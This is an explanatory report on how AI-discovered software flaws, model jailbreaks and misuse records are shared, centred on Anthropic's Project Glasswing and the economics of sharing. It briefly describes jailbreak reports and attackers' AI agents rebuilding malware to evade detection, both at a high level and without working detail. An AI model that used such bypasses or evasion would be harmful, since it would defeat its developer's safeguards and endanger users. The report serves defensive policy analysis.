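# Sharing AI security threat intelligence between partners and external organisations: benefits, risks and safeguards

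## What is shared, who shares it and who receives it

Threat intelligence is information about attackers, their methods and the weaknesses they use, which organisations share so that others can defend themselves. Banks, software companies and governments have exchanged it for decades. AI has added a large new supply, because models can now find security flaws in code faster than people can repair them, the models have weaknesses of their own, and the companies that run them can watch some attackers at work. The developers of the strongest models hold much of this knowledge, along with their partners, the organisations they give access to under agreed terms. Everyone else is an outside party, including many people who could use the knowledge.

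### One bug, from discovery to repair

Calread, an invented example, is a small open-source library that reads calendar invitations for several email programs and is maintained by one unpaid volunteer. Each invitation begins with the length of the event's title. Calread uses this number without checking it, so an invitation with a false number makes the library write past the end of the memory it set aside.

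Unlike many bugs, which are only a nuisance, this one is a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could use to do something the system's owner does not allow. Whoever writes the invitation can choose what lands in the neighbouring memory, and with enough care can make the email program run their own commands. An invitation written to do that is an exploit, which is code or a method that uses a vulnerability to carry out an attack. Someone can know about the flaw for months without managing to write the exploit.

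Suppose a bank's security team, using an AI model, finds the flaw on 1 March. The volunteer who maintains the software, known as the maintainer, doesn't know about it. This makes it a zero-day, a flaw that the software's developers didn't know about and so have had zero days to fix. The bank's finding could be wrong, so an engineer has to triage it, which means checking whether the flaw is real, how severe it is and how urgently somebody must handle it.

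On 4 March the engineer writes privately to the maintainer. This is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maintainer first and publishes only after a fix or an agreed deadline, often 90 days. Two companies that ship Calread inside their own products also need time to prepare, so the maintainer tells them about the vulnerability. All of them accept an embargo, a period in which they agree not to reveal it.

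By 20 March there is a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw. This one is two lines that compare the stated length with the real one. The flaw also gets a CVE identifier, a serial number in the public catalogue Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, so that a hospital, a scanning company and a regulator can be sure they mean the same flaw. On 2 April the embargo ends and the maintainer publishes the patch.

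Publishing the fix protects nobody until it is installed. A hospital that uses one of the email programs must wait for its supplier's update, test it and install it, perhaps in May. Meanwhile anyone can compare the old code with the new, notice the two added lines and work back to the flaw, and attackers do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes how attackers tried to use the company's Claude models, lists the race to exploit newly patched flaws among the habits of opportunistic criminals.

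### Software flaws, model weaknesses and records of misuse

Calread's flaw is an example of the most common kind of AI security intelligence, software flaws found by AI models. A useful report includes the program and version, the faulty lines, what an attacker would need and could gain, and steps to reproduce the fault. It may also include a working exploit or a proposed patch. The maintainer or vendor has to fix the flaw, and users have to install the fix. If the report leaks before then, it harms the users, who are usually neither the finder nor the maintainer.

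Reports of software flaws can also be very numerous. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another flaw, in the widely used video library FFmpeg, was 16 years old and lay in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. Such reports are also valuable to criminals. According to Anthropic, a suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters appeared to collect submissions from HackerOne, a platform where researchers report flaws for rewards, while attacking particular companies.

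Weaknesses in AI models are harder to trace to a line of code than those in ordinary software. The best known is the safeguard bypass, or jailbreak, a way of getting a model to give help that its safeguards should block. A report on one contains the wording or sequence of requests, the model version, what the model produced and how reliably the method worked. The developer can respond by retraining the model or by adjusting its classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the correction reaches every user at once, and users don't have to install anything. Models with downloadable weights are harder to fix because nobody can recall the copies already downloaded.

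Government testers supply some vulnerability reports. Anthropic gave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute early versions of the classifiers it uses against jailbreaks, and their testers found a range of vulnerabilities before and after the models' release. If such a report leaked, it would mostly hurt people who had no part in the exchange, because the bypass it described could make it easier to defraud them or break into their systems. The leak could also harm other developers if the same technique worked on their models.

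Observed misuse is the kind of shared information closest to traditional threat intelligence. A report of misuse describes who the attackers seem to be, what they did with the model and whom they targeted. It usually also includes indicators, which are technical traces, such as internet addresses or file fingerprints, that defenders can search for. Anthropic's September 2026 report, for example, describes a Russian espionage actor, which the company labels GTG-20006, that targeted more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it went undetected. The actor also broke into at least three companies that run hotel guest Wi-Fi and redirected guests' traffic to its own servers.

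The developer can ban an attacker's accounts, the targets can search their networks for the indicators, other developers can look for the same pattern, and the police can sometimes make arrests, but none of them can remove the threat with a patch. Each sees a different part of the operation. Microsoft, for example, had published its own account of the hotel method in July. If a misuse report leaks early, the attackers learn what investigators know and can move to new servers, and victims may find their names public before they have secured their systems. Indicators also go out of date quickly when an attacker rebuilds its tools automatically, so a slow, careful exchange can leave recipients with indicators that no longer work.

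There are many cases of misuse. One Anthropic analysis drew on 832 accounts the company banned for breaking its cyber rules between March 2025 and March 2026, with a summary of the activity on each. The kinds of intelligence also overlap. GTG-20006's kit included a chain of iPhone exploits, so a full record of that misuse would also describe software flaws, which a different group of people can fix.

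### The route from developer to outside party

In the simplest arrangement, a developer decides who may use a model, a partner runs it on code, and the partner shares the findings with an outside party. Since May 2026, Anthropic's confidentiality terms have allowed its partners to share their findings in this way.

Who shares findings and who receives them varies from case to case. Microsoft is both one of Anthropic's partners and the vendor of Windows, so it can repair a flaw in Windows without telling anyone outside the company. Anthropic also scans open-source code itself and writes directly to the maintainers. A security firm may use the model on behalf of its customers if Anthropic approves the service. Those customers receive finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed, such as a findings report, but not the model's raw output.

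Among outside parties, maintainers have the strongest claim to a software finding, because they can fix the flaw at its source. Other firms' security teams want to know whether they run the affected program and how to protect it until a patch arrives. Many belong to an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), where organisations in one sector, such as banking or health care, exchange threat intelligence. Regulators supervise those sectors and may ask what a bank or power company has done about a known danger. National cybersecurity agencies can warn a whole country, and law enforcement can pursue the attackers. The press reaches users whom no formal channel reaches, but it also reaches attackers.

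An organisation's role in this chain can change. NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, received access when Anthropic widened its programme in June, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Both would ordinarily wait for someone else's warning, but could now produce their own findings.

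### Project Glasswing

That programme, Project Glasswing, began on 7 April 2026. Anthropic believed its model Claude Mythos Preview could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and it expected others to build similar models soon. So it held back general release and gave the model to organisations that maintain important software, hoping they would find and fix the worst flaws before attackers had comparable tools.

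The launch partners were Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services; the hardware makers Apple, NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, bringing the initial total to roughly 50. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It expected partners to share information with one another as far as they could, and promised a public report within 90 days.

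On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more members of Project Glasswing, with headquarters in more than 15 countries. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that the new group added power, water, health care, communications and hardware, which were underrepresented in the first group, and that each member had to meet security requirements before receiving the model. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. It also said that the main delay now came from verifying, disclosing and patching flaws rather than finding them.

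Anthropic widened access again in August by letting business customers scan their own code with a newer Mythos model, and it set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security, as described in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. On 6 October, the company folded Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which had until then given vetted security teams looser safeguards on less powerful models, according to *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The safeguards on Anthropic's generally available models block most cyber work, so a defender who needs to test an exploit has to apply to the program. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers, all of which include Mythos models.

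| Tier | Main permitted work | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Simulated attacks with the owner's permission, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Attack tests on critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

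Defense Access requires identity checks and basic account security, while the two higher tiers also require background checks on staff and control over the devices they use. Anthropic reviews every new application for Specialized Access with the US government, but existing Glasswing members move into that tier without new approval for current models. An October version of the *Cyber Verification Program* page lists grounds for refusal that include the risk that someone could compel an organisation to hand over its access, or that a firm serving mainly military, intelligence or police customers would pass the capability on. The programme covers coordinated disclosure by default, so a member who finds a flaw in a library like Calread doesn't need special permission to tell the maintainer.

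The broadest totals for vulnerabilities found date from the October merger. According to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic's scans of open-source code had added another 5,500 by October. Over 33,000 of these flaws already carry a critical or high severity rating. The partners' figure comes from a survey of a limited number of them, and Anthropic estimates that the true impact is at least five times higher.

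The open-source work is better documented. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that, as of 2 November, outside reviewers had examined 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates and confirmed 6,009. A separate public ledger held 7,349 entries, with 5,087 marked as disclosed and 217 as fixed. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, focuses on the number of fixes, counting only 15 more since September against nearly 12,000 new findings.

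EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), published on 30 November, reports 629 patched findings. It also reports 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, the same as the ledger's figure for disclosed entries, so the gap between 217 and 629 probably reflects a different way of counting fixes more than a burst of patching in November. On either count, most of the disclosed flaws had no confirmed patch. Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that it had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

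These open-source figures leave out most of what the partners do. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that flaws Microsoft or Cisco find in their own products and quietly patch never appear in Anthropic's ledger. Some of that work may appear in the CVE catalogue. In *Disclosed CVEs*, Emberson (2026) counted about 1,300 high- and critical-severity entries from notable organisations in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record from before Mythos. The timing is consistent with a contribution from Glasswing, but the increase alone does not show how many of those flaws its partners found.

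## What changes when a developer lets partners share findings

For about the first five weeks of Project Glasswing, outsiders saw little of the partners' work, partly because the contracts under which Anthropic supplied the model required partners to keep it confidential. In May 2026 Anthropic loosened that requirement, and each partner could then decide whether to share its findings with outsiders.

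### The original confidentiality clauses

Anthropic says the partners themselves asked for confidentiality. According to the Reuters report *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026), they wanted assurances before sharing sensitive findings and worried that attackers would target them. Both concerns are reasonable. A bank known to have several hundred unpatched flaws is an attractive target, and if a bank admits to being in the programme, criminals can guess that it has a list of unpatched flaws.

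A confidentiality clause usually binds everyone who signs it. If it stops other members from discussing a bank's security flaws, it can also stop the bank from warning anyone outside the group. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* describes findings that reached Anthropic but not other defenders. Ownership was probably not the obstacle, since an archived version of Anthropic's commercial terms gives customers ownership of the model's output. A partner on similar terms could own a report about a flaw and still break its contract by showing the report to another organisation.

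Critics called the arrangement a non-disclosure agreement, or NDA. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters there was "never a specific Glasswing NDA", only protections built into the agreements partners signed. An NDA is a contract mainly about secrecy, and a confidentiality clause is a promise of secrecy inside a larger contract, but either can stop a partner from warning a hospital that needs to know.

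It is less clear how strictly the partners kept to the clauses. On 12 May Quartz (2026), citing Reuters and its unnamed sources, reported that large US banks with access to Mythos were already passing findings to community and regional banks that had no access. Anthropic began telling partners about the looser terms the same week, so the banks may have been using the new permission. The old clauses may also have allowed some private warnings. American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* says only that JPMorganChase could now share such findings formally for the first time.

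### Gottheimer's letter and the revised terms

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, made the best-known objection to the clauses in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He argued that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about an urgent danger, because one victim's data can help the next victim detect the same tactic sooner. The full text of the letter appears in the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026).

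Gottheimer gave the example of a large utility or hospital with access to Mythos. He said it should be able to tell smaller organisations in its industry that rely on similar software which vulnerabilities the model had exposed. He wanted "an appropriate vetting process" for the recipients, but did not say who should run it or what it should check. He also asked OpenAI to give the same freedom to members of Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for vetted security teams, and said that developers should not restrict disclosure to the Department of Homeland Security or the intelligence agencies.

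Gottheimer's letter probably did not prompt the change, although his office presented the change as a response to it. The letter became public on Monday 18 May, the day Anthropic confirmed the new terms. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* says that Gottheimer sent it that same day, but Babu reports that Anthropic had begun telling partners about the change the week before. Pressure from financial regulators may still have played a part. The Next Web says that they had been pressing privately for findings to be shared more widely.

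Under the revised terms, partners may generally disclose that they belong to Glasswing. They may also share findings, best practices, tools and code developed through the programme with security teams at other companies, industry bodies, regulators and other government agencies, open-source maintainers, the media and the public. This sharing must follow responsible-disclosure norms, which broadly means coordinated disclosure. The Next Web interprets those norms as including reasonable time for patching and limits on details that an attacker could use in an attack.

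Gottheimer had asked that partners be free to tell trusted organisations, and Anthropic went further by also letting them tell journalists and the general public. But its public description of the terms included no vetting process. The condition is more about how and when a partner shares than about whom it tells. A partner could describe a patched flaw to a newspaper and stay within the terms, but might break them by sending a working exploit for an unpatched flaw to a trusted competitor.

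Practices and tools are easier to share than findings because they need not point to any particular flaw. Much of the sharing visible in the first days involved practices and tools. On 18 May, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare published an account of its tests of Claude Mythos. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Loosening the Secrecy Around Claude Mythos* highlights Cloudflare's observation that the model could chain minor bugs into one serious exploit, and its invitation to other teams to compare notes. Computing reports that Cloudflare also warned of many false positives, especially in code written in C and C++. Cisco released the specification for a system like the one it uses to evaluate code, and Anthropic began offering qualifying customers' security teams the instructions that it and its partners had written for the model.

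The public knows the May terms only through Anthropic's statements to the press. In October, Glasswing members moved into the Cyber Verification Program, whose detailed terms are not in the public contract. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, applicants see and must accept any additional programme terms before they get access. Anthropic's help page permits coordinated disclosure, but outsiders cannot check how much of the rest of the May wording was kept.

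Anthropic is more guarded about weaknesses in its own models. Researchers who join its Model Safety Bug Bounty Program, which pays for reports of safeguard bypasses, must sign a non-disclosure agreement. The company's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* covers conventional flaws in its systems. Under that policy, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish, asks them to coordinate the timing, and promises never to stop them from reporting similar flaws in other companies' services. A researcher may therefore be freer to discuss a security flaw in Anthropic's website than a way around Claude's safeguards.

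### Permission without a duty to warn

The May change removed one obstacle to sharing, the risk that Anthropic would treat a warning as a breach of contract, but it gave nobody a right to be warned. If JPMorganChase finds a flaw in software that a community bank also uses, it can tell the bank immediately, wait for a patch or say nothing. The community bank has no claim to a warning under the terms as Anthropic described them, and it may never learn that JPMorganChase found the flaw.

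Anthropic also cannot release a partner from promises the partner has made to other companies. A software licence may forbid the partner from publishing test results, and a customer contract may bar it from disclosing details of the customer's network. A partner's lawyers would have to check those agreements even if Anthropic had no objection.

Some partners will have good reasons to stay quiet. The new terms did not remove the fear of attracting attackers. Preparing a useful warning also takes engineers away from fixing the partner's own systems, and a mistaken warning could damage a supplier's business. Anthropic has also been cautious, saying in its May update that it could not yet fully describe its partners' findings without putting users at risk. Three weeks after the terms changed, the security technologist Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026)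 that Anthropic was still withholding details and asking the public to trust it.

A general duty to share would cause its own problems. Quartz reports that Mythos was finding anywhere from several hundred to thousands of weaknesses at the banks, most of low to moderate severity. If every bank had to send every finding to every other bank, the serious ones would be hard to pick out. A duty limited to confirmed, severe flaws in widely used software would be more practical, although a partner often does not know who else runs the program. Gottheimer asked only that organisations be free to warn others, which would not help the smaller hospital in his example if the larger one chose not to share.

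### Who can fix the flaw, and whose consent matters

Suppose the bank that found the Calread flaw finds two more in the same week, one in its own mobile app and one in a payment system it licenses from a supplier. The May permission covers all three, but its practical effect is different for each.

The bank can repair its own app without asking anyone, as Microsoft can with Windows. The original confidentiality clauses did little to hinder such repairs. Mozilla, which was testing Mythos Preview, fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, released on 21 April, several weeks before the terms changed. According to American Banker, the security firm Palo Alto Networks disclosed 26 vulnerabilities, covering 75 separate defects, on 13 May, compared with its usual monthly total of fewer than five. Everyone who uses such products benefits from the fixes. Permission to share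 findings also lets partners explain a mistake to other companies that may have made it too.

Companies also tend to fix their own code faster. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a scanning product that then used a less capable model, customers patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. By 22 May, open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The two figures cover different mixes of flaws, and many of the open-source reports were recent. Still, Anthropic attributes much of the difference to customers repairing their own software, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

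The payment system is harder, because only the supplier can properly repair it. The bank can disconnect the system or restrict access to it, but probably lacks the source code and the right to change it. The bank may need the supplier's consent even to look for flaws, since some licences forbid customers to reverse-engineer a product. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, which sets rules for flaws the company itself finds, covers closed-source software only where Anthropic has authorisation to test it.

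The bank can report a finding to the supplier without asking permission. Deciding whether to tell the supplier's other customers is harder, and Gottheimer's hospital would often face that decision. An early warning lets a smaller hospital isolate a vulnerable machine before the patch is ready. But it also means more people could leak the flaw, and the supplier may object, a dispute that Anthropic's permission does not settle.

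Calread is open source, so the bank needs no consent to read the code or repair its own copy. It could make the two-line change the same day. Everyone else would still depend on the maintainer's release, so the maintainer's cooperation matters more than formal consent. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down because they need more time to write patches. Anthropic's disclosure policy now commits it to try to agree on a manageable pace before sending a project a large batch of findings. If the same weakness affects many projects, Anthropic aims to give every maintainer the information they need before the public learns of it.

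Permission to contact other companies is probably most valuable when a flaw is in a component that many products share. For example, Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices. The exploit it built would have let an attacker forge the certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity, and so run a fake bank site that looked genuine. A partner free to contact the companies that build the library into their products can help them prepare their own updates.

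### Unequal access to the model

Outside parties that receive shared findings do not get access to the model that produced them. The Next Web reports that critics had objected for two months to the head start of the 40 to 50 organisations then in Glasswing. It argues that the new rules extended this inequality, since outsiders got information through the partners instead of direct access to the model.

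A regional bank might learn from JPMorganChase about a flaw in a payment product that both banks use. It would not learn about flaws in the loan software that its own staff wrote, because JPMorganChase has no reason to scan that software. The partner also chooses whom to warn first, and may reasonably start with its own customers. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations competing for access to Mythos Preview spent two months lobbying Anthropic.

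Gottheimer answered that findings from one company's systems can help many others that may never get access to the model, or that lack the money or technical staff to use it. The model is expensive to use. According to Anthropic, once their credits ran out, Glasswing participants were to pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026) reports that Mike Krieger, one of Anthropic's leaders, said prices should be low enough to encourage use and high enough to fund the business. A small clinic with no security engineer would gain little from the model at any price, but it can install a supplier's update.

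This answer works well for software that many organisations share but poorly for software that only one of them runs, so firms with unusual systems need a way to scan their own code. Anthropic has widened access since May by admitting more partners, letting business customers run Mythos scans through Claude Security, and opening part of its verification programme to individuals. In August, Anthropic said that giving customers only a patch or an alert is much less risky than letting them instruct the model directly. Access is less unequal than when the sharing rules changed, though only a small group has the fullest access.

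### Comparable terms at OpenAI and Google

Neither OpenAI nor Google has published an equivalent permission to share findings. They may never have needed to, because their published terms do not contain the kind of restriction that Anthropic relaxed.

In April, OpenAI said it hoped participants in Trusted Access for Cyber would "share what they discover", but it did not make this a contract term. It also considers whether an applicant can strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem. In May it launched Daybreak, which, according to Gizmodo, let anyone request a scan of their code by filling in a short form.

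The contract, the Trusted Access for Cyber addendum, is narrower. It forbids customers to share login credentials with third parties, or to share or sell access to the model's capabilities without written consent. It lists responsible disclosure as an activity that OpenAI's abuse policy does not prohibit, but has no clause on sharing findings with other organisations. The addendum supplements a general services agreement or a negotiated enterprise contract, so a customer would also have to check that document for confidentiality terms. Stricter rules for government users exclude "downstream third-party use". This seems to refer to use of the model, but a cautious agency might also hesitate to share the results.

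On 2 September, Google started its Fairwind Program, which gives governments and selected companies early access to its cyber models. It had more than 650 partners at launch, according to *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026). The conditions in Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* limit the cyber model to partners' internal security teams, require partners to track employees' use, and forbid them to share, redistribute or sell access. The conditions do not cover what partners may do with their findings.

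A customer whose contract does not restrict findings does not need special permission to share them, but a company lawyer is more likely to approve an urgent warning if the contract clearly allows it. Gottheimer asked OpenAI for that assurance in May, and OpenAI's published addendum does not provide it.

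## What outside organisations gain

A warning about a software flaw makes a hospital safer only once somebody acts on it. Sometimes the supplier does nearly all the work and the hospital only has to accept an update. Other shared findings are useful only to organisations with their own security staff or programmers, and many of the organisations that most need help have neither.

### From a patch to a method

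Patches require the least work from outside organisations. Calread's two-line fix passes into every email program that uses the library, so it reaches people who have never heard of Calread. A browser can update itself overnight, but a hospital needs an IT team to test its updates first, and testing is hard to speed up. Cloudflare says that some security teams now aim to patch within two hours of a flaw's publication. A company whose tests take a day can meet that target only by skipping them. When Cloudflare let an AI model write patches, a few fixed the original bug but broke something else.

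Until the patch is ready, a temporary mitigation can stop attackers from exploiting the flaw. A company that learned of the Calread bug could make its mail server reject any invitation that gives a false title length, but it would need an engineer to write and test the filter. Alternatively, an ordinary administrator could turn off the automatic reading of invitations within minutes, though users would lose a convenience. Some protections don't require knowledge of the flaw. Anthropic recommends stricter default settings, multi-factor login and thorough logs because they help even when a patch arrives late.

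A detection rule describes an attack so that a security system can raise an alarm. For Calread, the rule would flag invitations with a false length. It should stay useful longer than an internet address, since an attacker can change servers in minutes but can't exploit this flaw without the false length. The recipient needs logs to search and someone to answer the alarm, including at night. A small clinic would probably have to pay a security firm for that.

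Programmers can learn from a finding even if they don't use the faulty software. For example, they can check their own code for the mistake in Calread, which trusted a length that a stranger supplied. Cisco's *An Open Specification for Agentic Security Evaluation* describes a way to automate this. When the company's AI agents confirm a flaw that its existing rules missed, they turn it into a general rule, and the next scan looks for the whole class of mistake. AI coding assistants can load the same rules so that programmers don't write the bug. An organisation that buys all its software gains nothing directly from this, though its suppliers might.

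A shared method can uncover flaws that nobody has found yet, but it requires the most from the recipient. Cisco's Foundry Security Spec is a blueprint for a harness, the software that gives an AI model its tasks and checks its results. It sets out eight core roles (including a detector and a validator), about 130 requirements, and eleven principles, each based on a failure in Cisco's own system. Cisco did not publish its code, which depends on the company's internal systems. The recipient has to build the harness, supply a strong model and find people to judge the output.

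Cloudflare's account shows why the harness matters. Cloudflare estimates that a general coding agent working alone on 100,000 lines of code usefully covers perhaps a tenth of a percent of what an attacker could target. So it runs about fifty agents at once on narrow tasks, and a separate agent tries to disprove each finding. If a flaw is in a shared library, further agents check whether an attacker's input can reach it through each Cloudflare program that uses the library. Cloudflare considers this check the most important stage. Another company using the library would need the same check on its own programs, which Cloudflare couldn't do without seeing their code.

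Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* advises anyone who builds software to begin with a simple prompt and improve from there. But Mozilla found that, although a harness may work on several projects, the steps around it, from removing duplicates to shipping fixes, have to suit each one. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort.

### One component in 200 hospitals

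Suppose 200 hospitals use the same component to receive medical scans, and only Hospital A has access to a model like Mythos. The numbers in this example are invented. Hospital A finds a serious flaw, confirms it and protects its own system on day 0. Of the other 199 hospitals, 79 have security staff and 120 do not.

If Hospital A tells the maintainer, a patch comes out on day 40. The 79 hospitals with security staff install it on day 45. Another 80 receive it in a supplier's update on day 90, and the last 40 still haven't installed it by day 180. Hospital A can also send the health sector's ISAC a mitigation, a setting that makes the component accept scans only from machines the hospital recognises. The same 79 hospitals apply it on day 10.

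| Who learns of the flaw | Hospitals protected on day 10 | Day 45 | Day 90 | Day 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The maintainer | 1 | 80 | 160 | 160 |
| The maintainer and the sector, with a mitigation | 80 | 80 | 160 | 160 |

Reporting the flaw to the maintainer provides most of the benefit. Without any report or warning, hospitals spend a combined 35,820 days unprotected over the 180-day period. A report to the maintainer reduces that to 17,955, and adding the sector warning reduces it to 15,190. The warning protects 79 hospitals 35 days sooner, though it doesn't increase the number eventually protected. The earlier protection matters a great deal if an attacker finds the flaw during those 35 days. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, which makes it more likely that someone else will find the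 flaw.

Nearly all the remaining exposure is at the 120 hospitals without security staff. If suppliers could change the setting remotely at those hospitals on day 10, total exposure would fall to 1,990 hospital-days. The example assumes that nobody leaks the warning. If somebody did, the hospitals that couldn't act on it might be worse off than if Hospital A had told only the maintainer.

The shortage of staff is real. *US launches program to deliver free cybersecurity help to rural hospitals* (Geller, 2026) describes small and rural health care organisations as among the country's most vulnerable operators of critical infrastructure. Utilities have a similar problem. In October the consultancy Accenture, the security firm Dragos and the SANS Institute, a training organisation, put $10 million into helping up to 500 small US utilities, or about $20,000 each if all the places fill. The money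 covers security tools, installation, training and continuing support, according to *Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to help under-resourced utilities bolster cybersecurity* (Greig, 2026).

Other schemes give outsiders the results of a scan but not the model. The security company Wiz, a Google subsidiary, invited all infrastructure operators to apply for free AI scanning (Geller, 2026, *Wiz uses AI to find vulnerabilities in railroads, hospitals*). Anthropic offers open-source projects free periodic scans, with a demonstration of each flaw and suggested patches. Projects get these reports faster than usual, but some may be inaccurate, so a volunteer still has to check them (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*).

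### Why organisations share too little

Hospital A does the work of preparing a warning, and the other hospitals benefit. Economists call such a benefit a positive externality, and they expect organisations to supply too little of anything that produces one. Each organisation is also tempted to free-ride, using what others share while contributing nothing.

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, worked this out for two firms. Firm 1 chooses its security spending, x₁, to make its total expected cost as small as possible:

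P₁(x₁, θ₂x₂) × L₁ + x₁

Here L₁ is firm 1's loss from a breach and P₁ is the chance of one. P₁ falls as firm 1 spends more and as it receives more knowledge from firm 2, which spends x₂ and shares a fraction θ₂ of what it learns. Firm 2 faces the same problem with the roles swapped. The model assumes that firms care only about average cost, that sharing is free, and that neither firm profits when the other suffers a breach.

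Gordon and colleagues first assume that an outside body can enforce sharing. In their simplest case, a dollar's worth of shared knowledge replaces a dollar of a firm's own spending. If two firms that would each spend $90,000 alone had to share half of what they learn, each would spend $60,000 instead. Each would be as secure as before while spending a third less, because it would also receive $30,000 worth of knowledge from the other.

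In the general model, sharing always lowers a firm's expected cost, but it can make the firm more or less secure. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a firm cuts its security spending so far that its chance of a breach rises slightly, from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm is still better off because it saves more than the added risk is expected to cost.

If the firms can choose how much to share, they share nothing. A firm that shares gets no direct return, and its partner responds by spending less on security, which leaves less for the first firm to learn from. Gordon and colleagues suggest charging each member for its partners' losses from breaches, minus the losses that would be expected even with ideal sharing. The sharing body would need to know each member's losses and how that member's spending affects its risk, and few members would want to reveal so much.

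Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reached a less pessimistic result by including customers in their model. Two firms sell competing products. Each first chooses how much to invest in security and how much information to share, then sets its price. Sharing can drive customers away if news of a firm's breaches leaks. But it also makes the rival's product more trustworthy, so the rival can charge more, and the firm that shared can then raise its own price without losing as many customers.

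Under these assumptions, the firms share some information but never all of it. More investment by one firm encourages the other to invest and share more, and firms do more of both when they are larger or compete more closely. The total is still less than would be best for society. The result also depends on customers becoming more confident in the rival when firms share. If sharing makes customers less confident, the firms share nothing. If shared knowledge lowers the rival's cost on each sale, the rival can cut its prices, which weakens the reason to share.

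Hospitals in different towns barely compete, so they are closer to the firms in the 2003 model. Security companies are closer to the firms in the 2005 model, since they can win customers by showing what they know. For example, Cloudflare says in its account of its Mythos tests that its products apply the defences it recommends.

Neither model quite fits a flaw in somebody else's software. A bank that uses Calread wants the maintainer to fix any flaws in it, so reporting one helps the bank as well as everyone else. The bank gains much less by writing a mitigation for its competitors, so free-riding is likely to be a bigger problem for sector warnings than for reports to maintainers.

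### Automated Indicator Sharing

The US government has run a large sharing service, Automated Indicator Sharing, since 2016. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) set it up under a 2015 law. The service is free and voluntary, and it passes indicators and defensive measures between computers as soon as it receives them. It carries mostly traces of attacks, so it resembles sharing misuse records more than sharing software flaws.

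Participation in CISA's automated sharing of cyber threat information grew for four years, then fell from 304 participants in 2020 to 88 in 2023, before rising to 105 in 2024, according to *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a report by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security. The volume of shared items fluctuated even more.

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
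|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Individual contributors account for most of the swings in the yearly total. The fall in 2022 came when a federal agency that had supplied about 9 million items stopped taking part. The recovery in 2024 came mainly from one private security platform, which supplied 89% of the items in the public collection and 83% of those in the federal one. The yearly total adds the two collections together, so it may count many items twice.

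Free-riding may be part of the explanation. CISA officials said that some federal agencies did not want to spend staff time preparing their knowledge for others. But other agencies said they had nothing original to contribute, and the inspector general also faulted CISA for doing too little to recruit participants. Legal risk may also deter participation. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a stopgap measure keeps the law's liability protections in place only until 11 December 2026.

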